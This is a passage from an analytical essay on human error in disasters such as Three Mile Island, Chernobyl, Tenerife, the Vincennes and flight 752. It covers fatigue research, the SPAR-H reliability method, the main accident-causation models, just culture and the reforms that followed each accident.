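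Logic puzzles may be the wrong test of decisions in emergencies, because the facts of an emergency keep changing. In 1999, Yvonne Harrison and James Horne had ten people play a marketing game while staying awake for about a day and a half. The players could still understand and criticise written arguments, but when the game's market changed, they stuck to strategies that had stopped working. Most ended up in serious financial trouble in the game, and they did much better after normal sleep. The group was tiny, but a tired shift at Three Mile Island behaved similarly when it kept explaining away a hot drain pipe for two hours.

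In 2003, Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker combined studies of industrial shift work and found that the risk of an accident or injury was about 30 per cent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. During the night, risk was highest in the first few hours and then fell, with only a slight rise between 3 and 4 a.m., even though people are sleepiest then. Either workers slow down or do less dangerous work towards morning, or tiredness is only part of the reason for the higher risk at night.

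A committee of sleep researchers led by Merrill Mitler made a more dramatic case in 1988, pointing to four nuclear accidents and near-accidents, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, that all began in the early hours. But a list of striking cases has no comparison group. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, among the most serious American reactor accidents before Three Mile Island, started around midday. Of the five disasters examined here, at least two happened between midnight and six. If accidents were spread evenly over the day, more than a third of groups of five would still have two or more in those hours.

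The case that fatigue contributed to the Tenerife collision is weak. The collision happened just after five in the afternoon, and the KLM crew had left Amsterdam that morning. They had probably been awake for several hours less than Dawson and Reid's volunteers had when they performed like people who had been drinking. The limit on the crew's working hours mattered mainly because it gave them a deadline.

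Fatigue does little to explain why the operators at Three Mile Island cut the cooling water. They were following their training, and the Davis-Besse crew had done the same thing in the evening. Fatigue is a better explanation for the shift's failure to revise its view over the next two hours, but nobody tested how alert the operators were.

The Chernobyl crew had been on duty for less than an hour and a half when the reactor exploded, so the length of their shift cannot have worn them out. The time of night may have dulled their attention, and some may have slept badly that day. The grid controller's delay mattered at least as much, because it gave the test to a shift that had not expected to run it. Better-rested operators would still have had no gauge for the reactivity margin and no warning about the control rods.

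### When fast decisions are good ones

Most of these experiments test students on unfamiliar tasks. The American psychologist Gary Klein studied people who make dangerous decisions for a living, and formed a much higher opinion of quick judgment. His work grew into the field of naturalistic decision making, which Hoffman, in a review for the US Office of Naval Research, describes as the study of decisions under high stress, high risk and uncertainty.

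In the 1980s Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult fires and identified 156 decisions they had made. In about 80 per cent of these, the commanders said they had not compared options, though the researchers had expected them to compare at least two. Klein called their approach recognition-primed decision making, in which a commander takes the first workable option. The commander sees a situation as a familiar type, which brings to mind what to look for, what should happen next and what usually works. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action and, if it seems likely to go wrong, changes it or moves on to the next one.

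This makes good use of limited time because the expert never draws up a list. A 1988 study of chess players by Roberta Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall supports it. When players had about six seconds a move instead of more than two minutes, the quality of moves fell more among ordinary club players than among very strong ones. Even so, when Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later used a computer to check hundreds of grandmaster games, they found more serious blunders in the faster ones.

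Klein's evidence from firefighters is limited because he interviewed them after the event. Commanders may forget options they considered, and those who recognised a pattern that wasn't there are less likely to tell the story as an example of their skill. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for research on errors of judgment, agreed on two conditions for trusting such intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. They also agreed that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

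A city fire officer sees many fires and soon finds out whether the water went to the right place. No captain in the Gulf had comparable practice at telling an attacking fighter from an airliner. Most unidentified aircraft flew past, so crews seldom learned whether they had guessed correctly. The Three Mile Island operators did have practice and feedback, but from a simulator that could not show a leak at the top of the pressuriser. During the accident, they quickly and confidently matched what they saw to the wrong pattern.

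Paries and Somvang (2017) argue in *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a review for Sweden's nuclear regulator, that past experience directs both what people notice and what they do. The more people are trained to follow set patterns, they suggest, the more an unforeseen event may confuse them. They cite the Vincennes crew as an example of people acting on a mistaken understanding of the situation. Klein's method depends on the expert doubting their understanding at this point and asking whether the expected signs have appeared. The captain of USS Sides did this when he checked the aircraft's behaviour against the pattern of an attack.

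### Putting a number on human error

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a whole plant by combining the failure rates of its parts, so they need to know how likely its operators are to fail. Estimating this is called human reliability analysis, and one of the most widely used methods is SPAR-H, which researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) explains where the method's numbers came from.

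SPAR-H starts from two base rates. A diagnosis, which covers any thinking or deciding, goes wrong 1 time in 100 under ordinary conditions. An action, such as pressing a button, goes wrong 1 time in 1,000. The analyst then considers eight performance shaping factors, the conditions that make errors more or less likely, and multiplies the base rate by a number for each. These are the main multipliers for diagnosis:

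| Factor | Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Barely enough | 10 |
| Time | Up to about twice what is needed | 0.1 |
| Stress | High | 2 |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded, for example by fatigue | 5 |
| Complexity | High | 5 |
| Training | Low | 10 |
| Procedures | Missing | 50 |
| Displays | Missing or misleading | 50 |

If there is not enough time at all, SPAR-H sets the chance of failure at 100 per cent.

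Suppose a crew in the early hours has barely enough time to diagnose a fault and is under extreme stress. The multipliers are 10 for time, 5 for stress and 5 for fatigue, or 250 together. Multiplying by the base rate of 0.01 gives 2.5, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H corrects this with a formula:

error probability = (base rate × M) / (base rate × (M − 1) + 1),

where M is the product of the multipliers. Here it gives 2.5 / 3.49, or about 72 per cent. The formula multiplies the odds of an error by M, which is how Bayes' rule treats a new piece of evidence. The crew might also press the wrong button, with a probability of 0.001 × 5 × 5, or 2.5 per cent, but this barely changes the total.

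The estimate depends heavily on the analyst's judgment. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, warn against counting the same influence twice. If the crew are stressed only because they are short of time, the analyst should count the deadline alone, which lowers the product of the multipliers to 50 and the estimated probability of error to 50 per cent.

The multipliers also imply that pressure is a smaller problem than bad equipment. At Three Mile Island, an analyst could reasonably enter 50 for misleading displays and 10 for training that did not match how the plant behaved. That gives an 83 per cent chance of error for a calm, rested crew in no hurry. Extra time would lower the estimate, but Whaley and colleagues cite the accident as a case in which operators had hours and still made mistakes. The accident is one reason they advise against estimates below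 1 in 100,000. Another reason is that a man in his forties has about a one in a million chance of dying of a heart attack in any given hour, so an operator can't be much more reliable than that.

These numbers are less exact than they look. Most come from a 1983 handbook written for the NRC by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann. Swain and Guttmann estimated a 10 per cent chance of a failed diagnosis after 20 minutes and a 1 per cent chance after 30. For extreme stress they estimated 25 per cent, while SPAR-H's multiplier gives 5 per cent. According to Boring and Blackman, the handbook noted that there was little data because such research is difficult and raises ethical problems. The developers filled the gaps with expert judgment, and acknowledge that the factors may not act independently or combine by multiplication.

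The laboratory results allow a rough check of SPAR-H's multipliers. The check assumes that performance follows a bell curve and that an error occurs when it falls below a fixed level, which normally happens 1 per cent of the time. A drop of 0.20 standard deviations, the effect of stress on working memory, would raise the error rate to about 1.7 per cent. A drop of 0.78, the effect of lost sleep on attention, would raise it to about 6 per cent. SPAR-H's multipliers of 2 for high stress and 5 for fatigue are therefore believable. Its multiplier of 5 for extreme stress may be right for real danger, but it is a guess, and it would need a drop of about 0.68, more than three times what ice water and public speaking produce.

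### The simulator crews

The NRC and organisations from ten countries tested such methods by comparing their predictions with how licensed crews behaved in a reactor simulator at Halden, Norway. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published by the NRC in 2014, assesses 14 sets of predictions, two of them made with SPAR-H.

In the hardest scenario, the plant's steam generators lost their water supply and began to boil dry, and the crews had to notice in time and switch to another way of cooling the reactor. The researchers had made two of the three water-level gauges fail, so the signal for switching given in the written instructions would never appear. Only three of ten crews switched before the generators were empty, and two of those did so because they had accidentally let the reactor's pressure rise, which triggered a different instruction. The others were between 4 and 24 minutes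 late. In an easier version with working gauges, every crew switched in time.

Stress did not distinguish the crews that succeeded from those that failed, and most crews showed no sign of time pressure about the decision. Much of the failure came from the broken gauges and from a procedure that kept people busy trying to restore the lost water supply. In one crew the operators suspected the gauges, but the supervisor disagreed, and they switched seven minutes too late. In the only crew that worked out the truth in time, the operator had to persuade a supervisor who seemed stressed. The crews knew they were in a simulator, so the study probably understates the effect of fear. They were also short-staffed, which made the task harder than it would be in a real control room.

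The predictions had mixed success. One Korean method identified the most difficult tasks but tended to assume that stress, time pressure and complexity go together, which the crews' results did not support. A French method, MERMOS, described well how crews would fail but was less good at ranking the tasks by difficulty. Another method, HEART, ranked the tasks well in a scenario about a leaking tube but not in the one about lost water. The study had ten to fourteen crews, too few to estimate the true failure rates precisely. Seven failures in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from a little under half to nearly nine-tenths.

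*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a method the NRC has since developed, which draws on human error data that its staff collected from many fields. The agency also commissioned work on whether the effects of several bad conditions should be added instead of multiplied. For the crew in the example above, adding the increase from each condition would reduce the multiplier from 250 to 18, and the estimated chance of failure from 72 per cent to 18 per cent.

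## Does "human error" explain an accident?

Engineers can estimate how often an operator will fail, but safety researchers have long disagreed about whether that failure explains the accident that follows. Much of the disagreement stems from one statistic.

### The 70 to 90 per cent figure

In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a handbook on preventing industrial accidents. He attributed 88 per cent of them to workers' unsafe acts, 10 per cent to unsafe equipment or conditions, and 2 per cent to unpreventable causes. He compared an accident to a row of falling dominoes that began with a worker's ancestry and upbringing and ended in an injury. He advised safety engineers to concentrate on the unsafe act or hazard just before the accident.

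In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) could not find the research behind these figures. Heinrich said he had used 12,000 insurance claims and 63,000 records from plant owners, but such files rarely recorded causes. He also attributed each accident to either a person or a machine, never both. A study of 91,773 injury cases in Pennsylvania in 1953 allowed both, and found unsafe acts in 93 per cent of the nonfatal cases and hazardous conditions in 92 per cent.

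Manuele prefers a rule associated with the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming, that 85 per cent of problems lie in the system and are management's responsibility. He says he reached a similar conclusion from reading more than 1,700 investigation reports. But he also says about 80 per cent of those reports had inadequate information about causes, so his figure is not much better supported than Heinrich's.

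Similar figures for the share of accidents attributed to human error still circulate. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, gives the usual range as 50 to 90 per cent, depending on the industry. *The concept of human error* (1999) gives 70 to 80 per cent for industrial accidents, and adds that investigators normally find several contributing faults yet typically name a pilot, train driver or process operator as the root cause. The best-known figure for roads, that human error causes 94 per cent of serious crashes, comes from the American road safety agency. The agency had assigned each crash the last failure in the chain of events, and warned readers not to treat this as the cause or as a finding of fault.

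Three Mile Island shows why such tallies mislead. Hamilton (1980), in *Managing Nuclear Reactor Accidents*, sorted the accident's causes into human errors, mechanical failures and design errors. The crew's misreading of the water level appears under all three headings, because the operators misunderstood the reading, a stuck valve had made it misleading, and the designers had given them no direct measure of the water in the core. A count that allows one cause per accident leaves out two of these causes. It also leaves out the accidents that operators prevent, so it can't show whether a plant would be safer without operators.

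Evidence that design can produce "human error" dates back to the Second World War, when the American psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied why B-17 bombers so often crashed on landing. The switches for the wing flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, and busy pilots were retracting the gear by mistake. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to the landing gear control and a wedge to the flap control. According to Read and colleagues, this and similar work made such errors virtually disappear.

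### Reason's layers of defence

The British psychologist James Reason classified errors by what the person intended. A slip is an action that does not go as the person intended, usually because of inattention, and a lapse is the same kind of failure in memory. A mistake is an action that goes as planned when the plan itself is wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. The officer aboard the Vincennes who pressed the wrong button five times made slips, and a better console might have prevented them. The Three Mile Island operators made a mistake when they applied a rule that was sound for most leaks to one it did not fit. Better training would have helped them, but more care in pressing buttons would not. Sometimes nobody can establish which kind of error occurred. Running Chernobyl's reactor with too few control rods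 in the core was a violation if the night crew knew how low the margin was, and a mistake if they didn't.

In 1997 Reason published the mature version of what is now called the Swiss cheese model. In the model, an organisation has several layers of defence, such as equipment, procedures and checks by colleagues, and each has holes. Some holes are active failures by people on the spot. Others come from latent conditions, which are flaws in design, training or organisation that may go unnoticed for years. An accident happens when holes in every layer line up. Larouzée and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace how the model developed from Reason's earlier ones and his encounters with other researchers.

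Layers of checks help most when they fail independently. If three independent checks each fail one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. Aboard the Vincennes, neither of the two officers in a position to check the petty officers' reports did so, so the chain had far fewer real checks than people.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the model a reinvention of Heinrich's dominoes. The Australian sociologist Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that she has confused two meanings of "cause". A falling domino is sufficient to knock over the next one, whereas a hole in one layer is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, because the next layer would normally have stopped it. Hopkins is right, and his reading also explains why an accident can have many causes and why removing any one of them would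 have prevented it.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow, the sociologist, was more pessimistic about adding defences. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways, so several small failures can combine into something operators did not expect and cannot see. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next with little chance to intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

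He also thought the two properties require opposite kinds of management. Operators facing unexpected interactions need freedom to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires prompt obedience to a central plan, and nobody can fully provide both. The Three Mile Island crew needed to think freely about strange readings, but they had learned to follow a rule about the pressuriser without question.

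Three Mile Island was Perrow's leading example of a normal accident. Hopkins argued in 2001 that even it did not fit Perrow's theory, because ordinary management failures were enough to explain it. The interaction of failures surprised the operators, but people at the reactor's supplier already knew about it from Davis-Besse. This is a strong objection to treating the accident as unavoidable. Perrow's broader claim is harder to judge because he offered no measure of complexity or coupling to test it with.

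### The "new view" and failures of control

From the early 1980s, the American researcher David Woods urged investigators to look past human error to the design and organisation that produce it. In *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, Dekker contrasts this "new view" with an old one in which systems are basically safe and unreliable people make them unsafe. In the new view, an error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere, and an investigation should start with the error rather than end there.

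Dekker starts from the principle of local rationality. "People do not come to work to do a bad job," he writes, so their actions must have made sense to them, given what they knew and wanted at the time. He cites Scott Snook, who studied how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Snook began puzzled and angry at the people involved but ended "sympathetic and unnerved", because he could find nobody who had behaved abnormally.

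Breaking rules can also be normal. Dekker cites research that found aircraft mechanics could not do about a third of maintenance jobs if they followed the formal procedures. The same improvisation usually gets aircraft repaired safely but occasionally leads to an accident, so he concludes that looking for "the cause" is a mistake.

Local rationality is a good rule for investigators because it makes them find out what someone knew. It is much weaker as a theory, because almost any action, even a careless one, makes sense to the person who takes it. Dekker's only exceptions are sabotage and psychiatric disorder. Investigators can use the principle to explain why the KLM captain at Tenerife thought he could take off, but not to determine whether most captains would have thought so.

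*Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) sets out an alternative model, STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control. In this model, accidents happen when nobody keeps a system within safe limits. Every controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a picture of the system's state and needs feedback to keep that picture accurate. Managers and regulators are controllers too, at higher levels. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve's lamp gave the operators a false picture, and the reactor's supplier did not use feedback from Davis-Besse to correct the operators' training.

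This model can describe accidents in which no part breaks. The track-number mix-up aboard the Vincennes may be an example, since the computers followed their rules throughout. But in hindsight every accident is a failure of control of some kind, so the model is more useful for finding missing feedback than for proving that a lack of control caused the accident. Hopkins also thinks it is much closer to Reason's model than Leveson admits.

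### Where the field stands

The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel took the new view further with "Safety-II", which asks researchers to study why things usually go right. This is sensible because inquiries mostly examine disasters. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, found no peer-reviewed evidence that Safety-II or related approaches reduce injuries, although he says they had already gained a foothold with regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand. He adds that they offer no new practical methods and borrow existing ones. Cooper is a safety consultant and calls his article a position paper, and a lack of evidence doesn't show that the ideas fail. Leveson accuses Hollnagel of attacking positions that nobody holds, and Hopkins accuses her of doing the same to Reason.

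Recent reviews describe a divided field. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) treats resilience engineering, the movement behind Safety-II, as a separate school. *The 'new view' of human error* (Le Coze, 2022) discusses the new view's ambiguities as well as its successes. Read and colleagues identify three groups of human factors specialists. Some still use the term "human error" because they think people must talk about errors to learn from them. Others use it only because it is convenient when talking to outsiders, and the rest have abandoned it as unclear and harmful. Read and colleagues expect the last group to grow, and they recommend neutral words such as "decision" and "action". However, their count of journal articles shows the term becoming much more common in the wider academic literature.

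### Responsibility and just culture

Critics often complain that system explanations leave nobody responsible. Dekker denies that they are an excuse for "shoving blame higher up into an organization", because in his view failure does not reside in individuals, departments or organisations. That answer makes the problem worse. Somebody at Babcock & Wilcox could have sent Bert Dunn's warning to the power stations, and the Soviet designers could have corrected the control rods. Their inaction presumably made sense to them too. Reason himself warned in 1997 that the search for distant causes might have gone too far.

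"Just culture" is an attempt to learn from mistakes while still holding people responsible. The practical argument for it is that people who expect punishment hide their mistakes, and the organisation then loses the reports it needs to find its latent conditions. But a promise never to punish anyone would protect the reckless. A European Union regulation on reporting aviation incidents, adopted in 2014, therefore protects staff from punishment for acts in keeping with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

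Someone still has to decide whether an act is culpable, and a prosecutor and an airline may disagree. Read and colleagues describe how Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, has spent years bringing prosecutors, pilots and controllers together to discuss this. One widely used aid is the substitution test, which Reason included in his own guide to deciding who is culpable. The assessor imagines someone equally competent in the person's place and considers whether they might have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, blame is probably misplaced, and punishing or replacing the individual will not prevent a repeat.

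### Would another competent crew have done the same?

| Decision | Evidence about what others would do | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting emergency cooling at Three Mile Island | The Davis-Besse crew did the same thing 18 months earlier | Yes |
| Missing the stuck valve for over two hours | The Davis-Besse crew found theirs in about 20 minutes, at much lower power | Less likely |
| Pressing Chernobyl's shutdown button | It was the normal way to shut the reactor down quickly | Yes |
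| Going on with the Chernobyl test after the power collapsed | No direct comparison, but psychologists found the staff typical of Soviet plants | Quite possibly |
| Ordering an attack on flight 007 | Soviet fighters had fired on another Korean airliner in 1978, killing two passengers | Probably, within the same air defence force |
| Firing on Iran Air 655, given the reports Captain Rogers heard | Two senior reviewers supported the decision, while a nearby captain judged the aircraft harmless | Probably |
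| Reporting that Iran Air 655 was descending | USS Sides read the altitude correctly, but its crew were not in a gunfight | Unclear |
| Taking off at Tenerife | The captain's own co-pilot had just stopped him once, and his engineer questioned whether the runway was clear | Probably not |

The answers differ within a single accident as well as between accidents. Rogers passes the test fairly easily if it starts from what he had been told, but the inquiry then moves to the people who told him. He does less well if it starts earlier, with his decision to pursue gunboats into Iranian waters, because Commander Carlson and others already thought him unusually aggressive.

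Tenerife fits the new view least well. Much of the confusion there passes the test, because most of the investigators who first heard the tape also misunderstood the co-pilot. But the captain's early start and his reply to the engineer probably fail it. Hurry and the ambiguous clearance make his behaviour understandable, but most captains probably would not have done the same, although nobody has measured how often captains took off this way.

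The answer also depends on who counts as an equally competent substitute. Another Soviet commander might well have ordered the attack on flight 007, but that would do little to justify the decision and would suggest that the force's habits and rules were at fault. The test is lenient whenever a whole profession shares the same bad training or norms, which is the problem of correlated error. If a substitute would have done the same, the individual is cleared, and investigators should turn to whoever set the training and the rules.

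People applying the substitution test also know the outcome, so hindsight bias can make them too sure that they would have acted differently. Hopkins argues that hindsight is dangerous for assigning blame but useful for prevention, because it reveals what the people involved could not see. The substitution test is used to assign blame, so it is better to ask people who don't know the outcome, or to look for crews who faced the same situation. A crew at Davis-Besse faced the same situation as the crew at Three Mile Island, which is the main reason the verdict on that accident is so secure.

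### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame for something they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

Her first example is Three Mile Island. Two weeks after the accident, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error", and she notes that another newspaper story mentioned the control room's poor design only at the end. Her second is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. At one point the stall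 warning stopped because the readings were too extreme for the computer to accept, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish doesn't think operators are always blamed unfairly. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault, and the press blamed the machine. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. She infers that operators are most at risk of unfair blame straight after a well-publicised accident.

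Her evidence is a handful of cases and headlines, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. Part of it has some experimental support. Read and colleagues cite research by Michael Nees and colleagues in which news reports that blamed an individual made people more willing to punish that person and less willing to hold the organisation responsible.

Chernobyl fits the idea well, though it was developed for automated systems. The Soviet account of 1986 blamed the operators and left out the fault in the shutdown system. The operators had made serious errors, which shows that a person can be partly at fault and still take blame that belongs to a machine's designers. The Vincennes case does not fit, because the US Navy defended its Aegis system without punishing the crew.

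Elish's most recent case was a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Its software failed to recognise the woman correctly, and the car's own automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver was looking down shortly before the crash. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

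## Did new training, displays and procedures prevent repeats?

Each of the five disasters led to changes in equipment, rules or training, but it is hard to show that they worked. Such accidents are so rare that decades can pass without another one even if a reform is useless. Researchers therefore also count the smaller errors that can lead to accidents, test crews in simulators, and look at what people did when a similar situation came up.

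### Take-off phrases and crew training

After Tenerife, aviation authorities reserved the word "take-off" for giving or cancelling a take-off clearance. Pilots and controllers otherwise say "departure", and a controller who wants an aircraft to wait on the runway says "line up and wait". If a crew without clearance says "take-off", the controller knows that something is wrong.

Standard radio phrases cannot prevent every misunderstanding by a hurried crew. On 2 January 2024 a controller at Tokyo's Haneda airport told a coast guard aircraft carrying earthquake relief that it was "number one" for departure and should taxi to the holding point. The captain understood this as permission to enter the runway. A warning on the controller's screen showed the intrusion for about a minute, but he did not notice it, and a Japan Airlines jet landed and hit the smaller aircraft. Five of the six people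 in the coast guard aircraft died, and all 379 on the jet escaped.

The other remedy was crew resource management (CRM), which United Airlines turned into a full training programme in 1981. Crews fly a complete simulated flight in which things go wrong, then watch a recording of how they worked together. Junior crew members practise stating a concern, saying what they want done and repeating it if the captain dismisses it, and captains practise asking for such warnings. A flight engineer with this training might have told the KLM captain to stop instead of asking him a question.

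In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management (CRM) training. In most of them, crews liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the reviewers could not tell whether it made flying safer. In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Robert Helmreich, a psychologist who helped develop the training, found that its effect on attitudes faded without refresher courses and that a small minority of pilots rejected it.

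Accident records give some evidence that the training worked. Susan Baker and colleagues studied 558 mishaps at American airlines between 1983 and 2002. Mishaps involving poor interaction between crew members fell from 2.8 to 0.9 per million flights, and those involving poor decisions fell from 6.2 to 1.8. The total mishap rate hardly changed, because other kinds, such as those on the ground, became more common. The training may have caused the two declines, but aircraft, weather information and airport equipment were also improving, and no group of airlines went without the training for comparison.

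Hospitals have tested this kind of training more rigorously. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that when American veterans' hospitals introduced similar training for surgical teams, deaths fell by 18 per cent at the 74 hospitals that had completed it and by 7 per cent at 34 that had not yet started. A later trial assigned 31 French hospitals at random to have team training or not, and surgical results improved by about as much without it. The French trial is stronger evidence because it was randomised, and it suggests that some of the gains people credit to team training would have happened anyway.

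### Procedures that do not depend on a diagnosis

Before Three Mile Island, a crew in an emergency had to work out what had gone wrong and then open the procedure for that event, so a wrong diagnosis led them to follow the wrong instructions. The American nuclear industry replaced these procedures with symptom-based ones, which tell operators to protect a few essential functions, such as stopping the chain reaction, keeping the core covered and removing its heat, whatever the cause.

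A typical procedure now lets operators cut emergency cooling only if the water is safely below its boiling point, the steam generators are removing heat, the pressure is steady or rising, and the pressuriser has a normal level. This rule, like the one Bert Dunn had proposed, would have kept the pumps on at Three Mile Island even though nobody had found the stuck valve. Control rooms also gained a meter that combines temperature and pressure to show how close the water is to boiling.

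The NRC put an engineer on each shift to advise the operators, and from 1987 it required simulators that reproduce the operators' own plant. The industry set up its own institute in 1979 to inspect plants and circulate reports of incidents, as nobody had done with the warning from Davis-Besse.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to less than one by 2000. American reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years when the accident happened, and have run for more than 4,500 since without another meltdown. If the risk had never changed, there would have been about an 8 per cent chance that the only meltdown came in the first 400 reactor-years. Luck is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation for the lack of a second one.

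The new procedures depend on accurate readings. The crews in the Halden simulator had procedures of this type, and most acted too late when gauges failed. At Fukushima in 2011, after a tsunami cut the power, a gauge for Unit 1 showed water above the fuel when the core was probably already badly damaged.

Training operators also does little about pressure to keep a plant running. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. The NRC had allowed the owner to put off an inspection by several weeks.

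### Changing the reactor instead of the crew

The Soviet Union did not copy these reforms. In its second report on Chernobyl, the IAEA said the accident had shown that the lessons of Three Mile Island "had not been acted upon in the USSR", particularly those about operator training and control room design. After 1986, Soviet engineers changed both the reactor and the rules.

| Feature of the RBMK reactor | April 1986 | After the changes |
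|---|---|---|
| Added reactivity if all the water turns to steam | 4 to 5β | About 0.7β |
| Reactivity margin at which the crew must shut down | 15 rods | 30 rods |
| Time for the control rods to go all the way in | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown system | None | 24 rods, in about 2.5 seconds |
| Water below the graphite of a fully withdrawn rod | 1.25 metres | None |

Engineers reduced the steam effect by fixing extra neutron absorbers in the core and using more highly enriched fuel to compensate. The fixed absorbers now take up more of the neutrons, so it matters less when water stops absorbing its share. Because the gain is now below β, losing all the water could no longer cause an explosion like the one at Chernobyl by itself. The new rods cannot push water out of the bottom of the core as the old ones did. The plants also tightened control over who could switch off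 emergency systems.

The absence of another explosion is weaker evidence that the changes worked than it seems. RBMK reactors had run for about 80 reactor-years before the accident and have run for nearly 500 since. If the risk had stayed the same and one explosion had occurred in that whole period, there would have been about a one in seven chance of it happening in the first 80 reactor-years. The physics is much better evidence, because engineers can calculate the steam effect and check the result by measuring it at a working reactor. The changes also protect a crew that breaks the rules, as the crew in 1986 did. However, the reactors still lack the full containment building that kept most of the radioactive material inside Three Mile Island.

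### A treaty and a misaligned launcher

In May 1984, eight months after the Soviet Union shot down flight 007, ICAO's members agreed to add Article 3 bis to their founding treaty. It requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and not to endanger the people aboard when they intercept one. States may still order an intruder to land, and they keep their right of self-defence. The article came into force only in 1998, once enough states had ratified it. The United States also promised in 1983 to open its GPS navigation system to civil aircraft, which made a navigation error like flight 007's much less likely.

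The article can restrain someone who knows that the target is civilian, and it might have restrained the Soviet commanders, who at least had doubts about their target. But missile crews on the ground were responsible for most of the worst airliner shootdowns since 1998, and they thought they were firing at something else or did not know the airliner was there. In 2001, for example, a missile fired during a Ukrainian exercise destroyed a Siberia Airlines flight.

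The clearest case of a repeat is Ukraine International Airlines flight 752. At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterattack, so it put its air defences on the highest alert and placed missile launchers near Tehran's international airport. Flight 752 took off from there at 06:12, and one of the launchers shot it down within three minutes, killing all 176 people aboard.

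According to Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, Iran's first report attributed the shootdown to a launcher whose radar was misaligned by 107 degrees. The crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar to north. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, by a government team that drew on classified intelligence, gives 105 degrees. Either error would have made an airliner climbing out of the airport, to the south-east, look like a target approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

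The radar picked up the airliner at 06:13:56, and the operator took it for a cruise missile. By Iran's account, he tried to reach his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that he then fired without the confirmation that procedure required. The first missile exploded about a minute after detection, and he fired a second one.

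Iran had one safeguard for departing flights: the military had to approve each one before it started its engines. The military approved flight 752 at about 05:55, so the air defence organisation knew that an airliner was about to leave. Either this information did not reach the launcher's operator, or he did not connect it with a target that seemed to come from somewhere else.

Iran mainly blames the operator. The Canadian team thinks his commanders had many chances to find the fault. Nine flights had left the airport before flight 752 that day, four of them after the time Iran says the launcher moved. They flew similar paths, so a misaligned radar would have shown them in the wrong place too, and checking it against any one of them would have exposed the error. The team also faults Iran for keeping the airspace open and not warning airlines. At 03:40 the American aviation regulator had barred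 American carriers from the area, citing the risk of "miscalculation or misidentification", but the Ukrainian airline was not on its distribution list.

The Canadian team had no access to the launcher, the wreckage or the witnesses, and it was not neutral, since Canada had lost 55 citizens. It thought it very likely that the launcher had tracked the earlier flights, but could not confirm this. Its criticism of the decision to keep the airspace open is better supported, because nobody disputes that airliners kept taking off past launchers on high alert. The team found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown. An Iranian court later sentenced the launcher's commander to ten years in prison and nine others to shorter terms.

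Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought a case against Iran before ICAO's council in January 2024 under Article 3 bis. A ruling may help the families, but no treaty would have stopped an operator who mistook the airliner for a cruise missile.

### The Navy's research on stress

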